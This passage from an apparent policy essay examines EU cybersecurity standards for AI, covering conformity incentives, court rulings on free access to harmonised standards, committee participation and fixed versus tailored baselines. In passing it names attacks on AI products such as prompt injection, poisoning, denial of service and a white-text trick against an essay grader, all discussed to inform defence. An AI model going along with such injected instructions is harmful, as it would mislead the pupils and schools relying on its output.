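|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few buyers or courts ask about the standard | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 4 |
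| Nearly everyone asks about it | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 2 |

In the first row, careful companies are one and a half times as likely as careless ones to conform (90% divided by 60%), and careless companies are four times as likely not to conform (40% divided by 10%). Once nearly everyone asks about the standard, careless companies produce the documents too. A buyer can then learn almost nothing from conformity about whether a company is careful, though failure to conform is still a useful warning.

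Security measures adopted only to tick a box can still protect people. Some careless companies in the second row would have introduced access limits and recovery plans only because a customer demanded them. The CNIL considered attacks most likely on the ordinary parts of an AI system, and simple precautions can stop many of those. Box-ticking is most harmful with requirements such as threat modelling, where a company can buy a template, fill it in and learn nothing. Buyers and authorities could reduce this problem by asking for the results of test attacks on the current version of the model, which are harder to produce from a template.

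### Which attacks the standards cover

The strongest support for the third premise is prEN 18282, which follows the list of attacks in the AI Act. ETSI's provisions cover some of the same attacks.

In the Advisory Group's opinion, Beltrán Pardo and colleagues independently list weaknesses of AI that need special attention. These include model poisoning, prompt injection, evasion, the extraction of information and denial of service. In a denial-of-service attack, someone overloads a system so that others cannot use it, for example by sending an essay grader thousands of very long essays. Neither ETSI's provisions nor the headings of prEN 18282 name this attack. However, ETSI recommends limits on how often customers can query a model, and prEN 18282's definition of an incident includes loss of availability. Conventional security standards may also cover this attack.

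Both documents give little space to prompt injection. This gap is more worrying because, for many products built on language models, prompt injection is the attack an ordinary user is most likely to try.

The defences against an attack may also fail even when the documents cover it, as the recent experiments on prompt injection showed. Both documents acknowledge that some risk will remain. Cadzow was less cautious when he told the trade press that organisations could now have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient.

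Supporters can fairly answer that no security baseline stops every attack. Building regulations do not prevent every fire, yet they still count as a baseline. But building regulations usually specify how long a fire door must resist flames. The comparison would be stronger if the AI standards contained similar figures for resistance to hidden instructions or poisoned essays.

### Whether outsiders can check compliance

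An outsider can check many of the requirements for records and settings, and EUCC shows that laboratories can apply a common method to products. The argument is weak on the model's behaviour, because testers have no agreed set of attacks or pass marks for it.

The Advisory Group suggested how to fill this gap. The Cybersecurity Act excludes certification from the group's task of advising ENISA, so it wrote about evaluation methods instead. Its most interesting suggestions use two comparisons with transport.

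The first comparison is with Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. A similar private organisation could oversee security baselines for AI. The EU could require companies to have their systems assessed before selling them, and could set a minimum acceptable result.

Crash tests let buyers compare cars because every car hits the same barrier at the same speed. A fixed test for AI would lose value over time because attackers, unlike a barrier, learn from earlier attempts.

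The second comparison, with the EU's aviation safety agency, suggests a partial solution to this problem. A regulator could order changes to an AI system already in use, keep it off the market until the company had fixed a problem, and publish the lessons so that others could update the baselines. Every system would need a named owner whom the regulator could contact. In the essay grader example, a school that discovered a new trick with white text could report it, and the regulator could require every seller of similar products to test for it.

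This would be expensive, and it depends on regulators recruiting people who know how to attack language models. Retraining, which Pascu listed among the difficulties of certifying AI, would also add to the testers' work. Still, the proposal describes fairly precisely what would make the fourth premise true for models: common tests, published results and someone with the power to act on them.

### Whether the standards are available and in use

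A company that wants guidance on AI security can start today with the free ETSI standard, the ISO management-system standards and the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission announced in November 2026.

The document most relevant to the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, prEN 18282, is still a draft, and the few known certificates, such as the 16 under EUCC, do not show wide use. Certificates are a poor measure of use because a company can follow a standard without paying anyone to confirm it, but this also means that nobody knows how many companies do so.

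Small companies face another obstacle because, as Beltrán Pardo and colleagues note, small and medium-sized organisations often have neither a system for managing information security nor a risk policy. A small start-up can download the 72 provisions and still not know where to begin. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues recommend a simple worksheet showing the minimum steps for adopting a product that contains AI. This might help the average small company more than another standard would, although it would carry less weight in court.

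### Who can read the standards

Even a finished standard is of limited use to people who cannot read it. The German edition of CEN and CENELEC's draft costs at least €149.80, and a provider will need other standards as well. This is a minor expense for most companies but a more serious obstacle for a parent, journalist or student who wants to know what an essay grader should withstand.

The Court of Justice dealt with access to standards in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing commercial interests, including copyright. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal in 2021.

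On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* describes this as a landmark decision that harmonised standards form part of EU law and should be freely accessible. EU institutions may withhold a document to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest here because harmonised standards can specify people's rights and obligations, and people may need to read them to verify whether a product complies with the law.

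The same reasoning would apply to AI. Suppose CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the seller of the essay grader claims the presumption of conformity. A parent who disagreed would have to show that the grader did not meet the standard or that the standard was inadequate, and could not realistically show either without having read it.

The standards bodies and the applicants' lawyers disagree about how far the judgment goes. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that CEN and CENELEC considered the copyright in harmonised standards unaffected. In their view, access to a standard does not include the right to copy or distribute it. The applicants' lawyers expected "a full reset" of the system, because national bodies could hardly sell documents that the Commission had to provide free of charge.

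Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the judgment requires the EU to publish the standards without waiting for requests, but concedes that the judgment's reach is somewhat ambiguous. The Commission also reads it broadly. According to *Uncertainty in standardisation*, published by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), the Commission believes the public must have free access to all harmonised standards, including those derived from international ones.

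That reading brought the Commission into conflict with ISO and IEC, the international organisations that own the underlying texts, and they sued it in December 2024. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) lists their complaints, including that the Commission failed to consult them and did not assess whether disclosure would harm international relations. The dispute would probably affect prEN 18282 less than a standard adopted unchanged from ISO, because the draft is a European text that borrows some international definitions.

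If standards were free, national standards bodies would lose the sales income that supports their work and would have to replace it with public money or higher fees from participants. Higher fees could make it harder for charities and small companies to take part. ETSI shows that free access is possible, but its members pay to help draft the standards it gives away. Public funding would be easier to defend for standards that have legal effects.

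The judgment also does not cover prEN 18282 at this stage, because it concerns harmonised standards and prEN 18282 is still a draft. People who wanted to influence the draft had to rely on whatever access their national standards body offered during the enquiry. If they read the text only once it has legal effect, they can check a product against it but are too late to influence its content.

### Who writes the standards

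The committee responsible for the AI Act standards is open to organisations other than companies. ETUC reports that the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, including organisations representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and children's rights. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 organisations have partner or liaison status in the committee. These can comment on drafts, while the national standards bodies vote.

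CEN-CENELEC defends the process as open to all national members and interested parties at the enquiry stage. This is partly right, since people can comment through their national body without joining it. But lack of time and knowledge limits participation more than the rules do. An employee of a large technology company can work on a cybersecurity draft for months as part of the job, while a children's charity may have one person for all of AI, who must follow several drafts at once and may have no background in security.

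The committee lacks experts, and ETUC reports that Commission officials attributed much of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise. The shortage makes companies that employ such experts more important to the outcome, even if nobody intends to favour them. The committee has surveyed its participants about matters such as the interests they represent and the time they can spare, and a group within it has proposed ways to involve more people.

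As an outside check, the Commission reviewed a working draft of the cybersecurity standard in 2025 and found that it needed several improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafters then began what ETUC describes as a comprehensive redraft. It is reassuring that the Commission paid attention to the text, but the drafts are confidential, so the public cannot see which weaknesses it found. The European Ombudsman's request for more transparency in November 2026 suggests that the existing safeguards are not enough.

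Reform may come through the new regulation on standardisation that the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that supports open-source software, and notes that it includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute under certain conditions. However, the small business association SMEunited fears that the proposal reduces small businesses' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, according to its statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

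The proposal would also let companies use interim standardisation results to support a claim of conformity. This could help providers that need guidance before a standard is finished, but it would give some legal weight to texts that fewer people had checked, so access to drafts would become more important.

### The case against a fixed baseline

Some of the objections above assume that a clear baseline would be desirable if standards bodies could produce one, but some people doubt this. Digital Watch's *Key AI cybersecurity issues identified by ENISA* summarises ENISA reports which proposed that security and privacy controls should fit each organisation's circumstances. The Joint Research Centre's experts take a similar view of concrete security measures.

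The first argument for judging security case by case is that some security failures do more harm than others. A single minimum for anonymous practice essays and psychologists' reports on named children would be either too strict for the essays or too lax for the reports. If it were too lax, a company that met it could cite its compliance to resist an authority that asked for more.

A fixed list also helps attackers. Anyone can read a public standard, so an attacker can learn which 500 tests every certified grader has passed and try something else. An investigator who examines one system at a time can probe its particular weaknesses and need not announce the method beforehand.

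These arguments are persuasive against detailed rules for every system, but less so against having any minimum at all, because individual judgement protects people only if someone competent exercises it. Under the AI Act, the seller of the essay grader assesses its own product. Data protection authorities cannot examine every AI system, and many investigations begin only after harm occurs. In practice, without a fixed minimum, the seller often decides what is appropriate.

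The Advisory Group's idea of several baselines could combine the two approaches. A baseline for AI exam graders could require that the model cannot open other pupils' files and that teachers confirm every mark. An assessor would then decide how much further testing a particular grader needed, given the pupils it grades and the systems it connects to. The seller could dispute the extra tests, but it could not cite its own tolerance for risk to avoid the baseline requirements.
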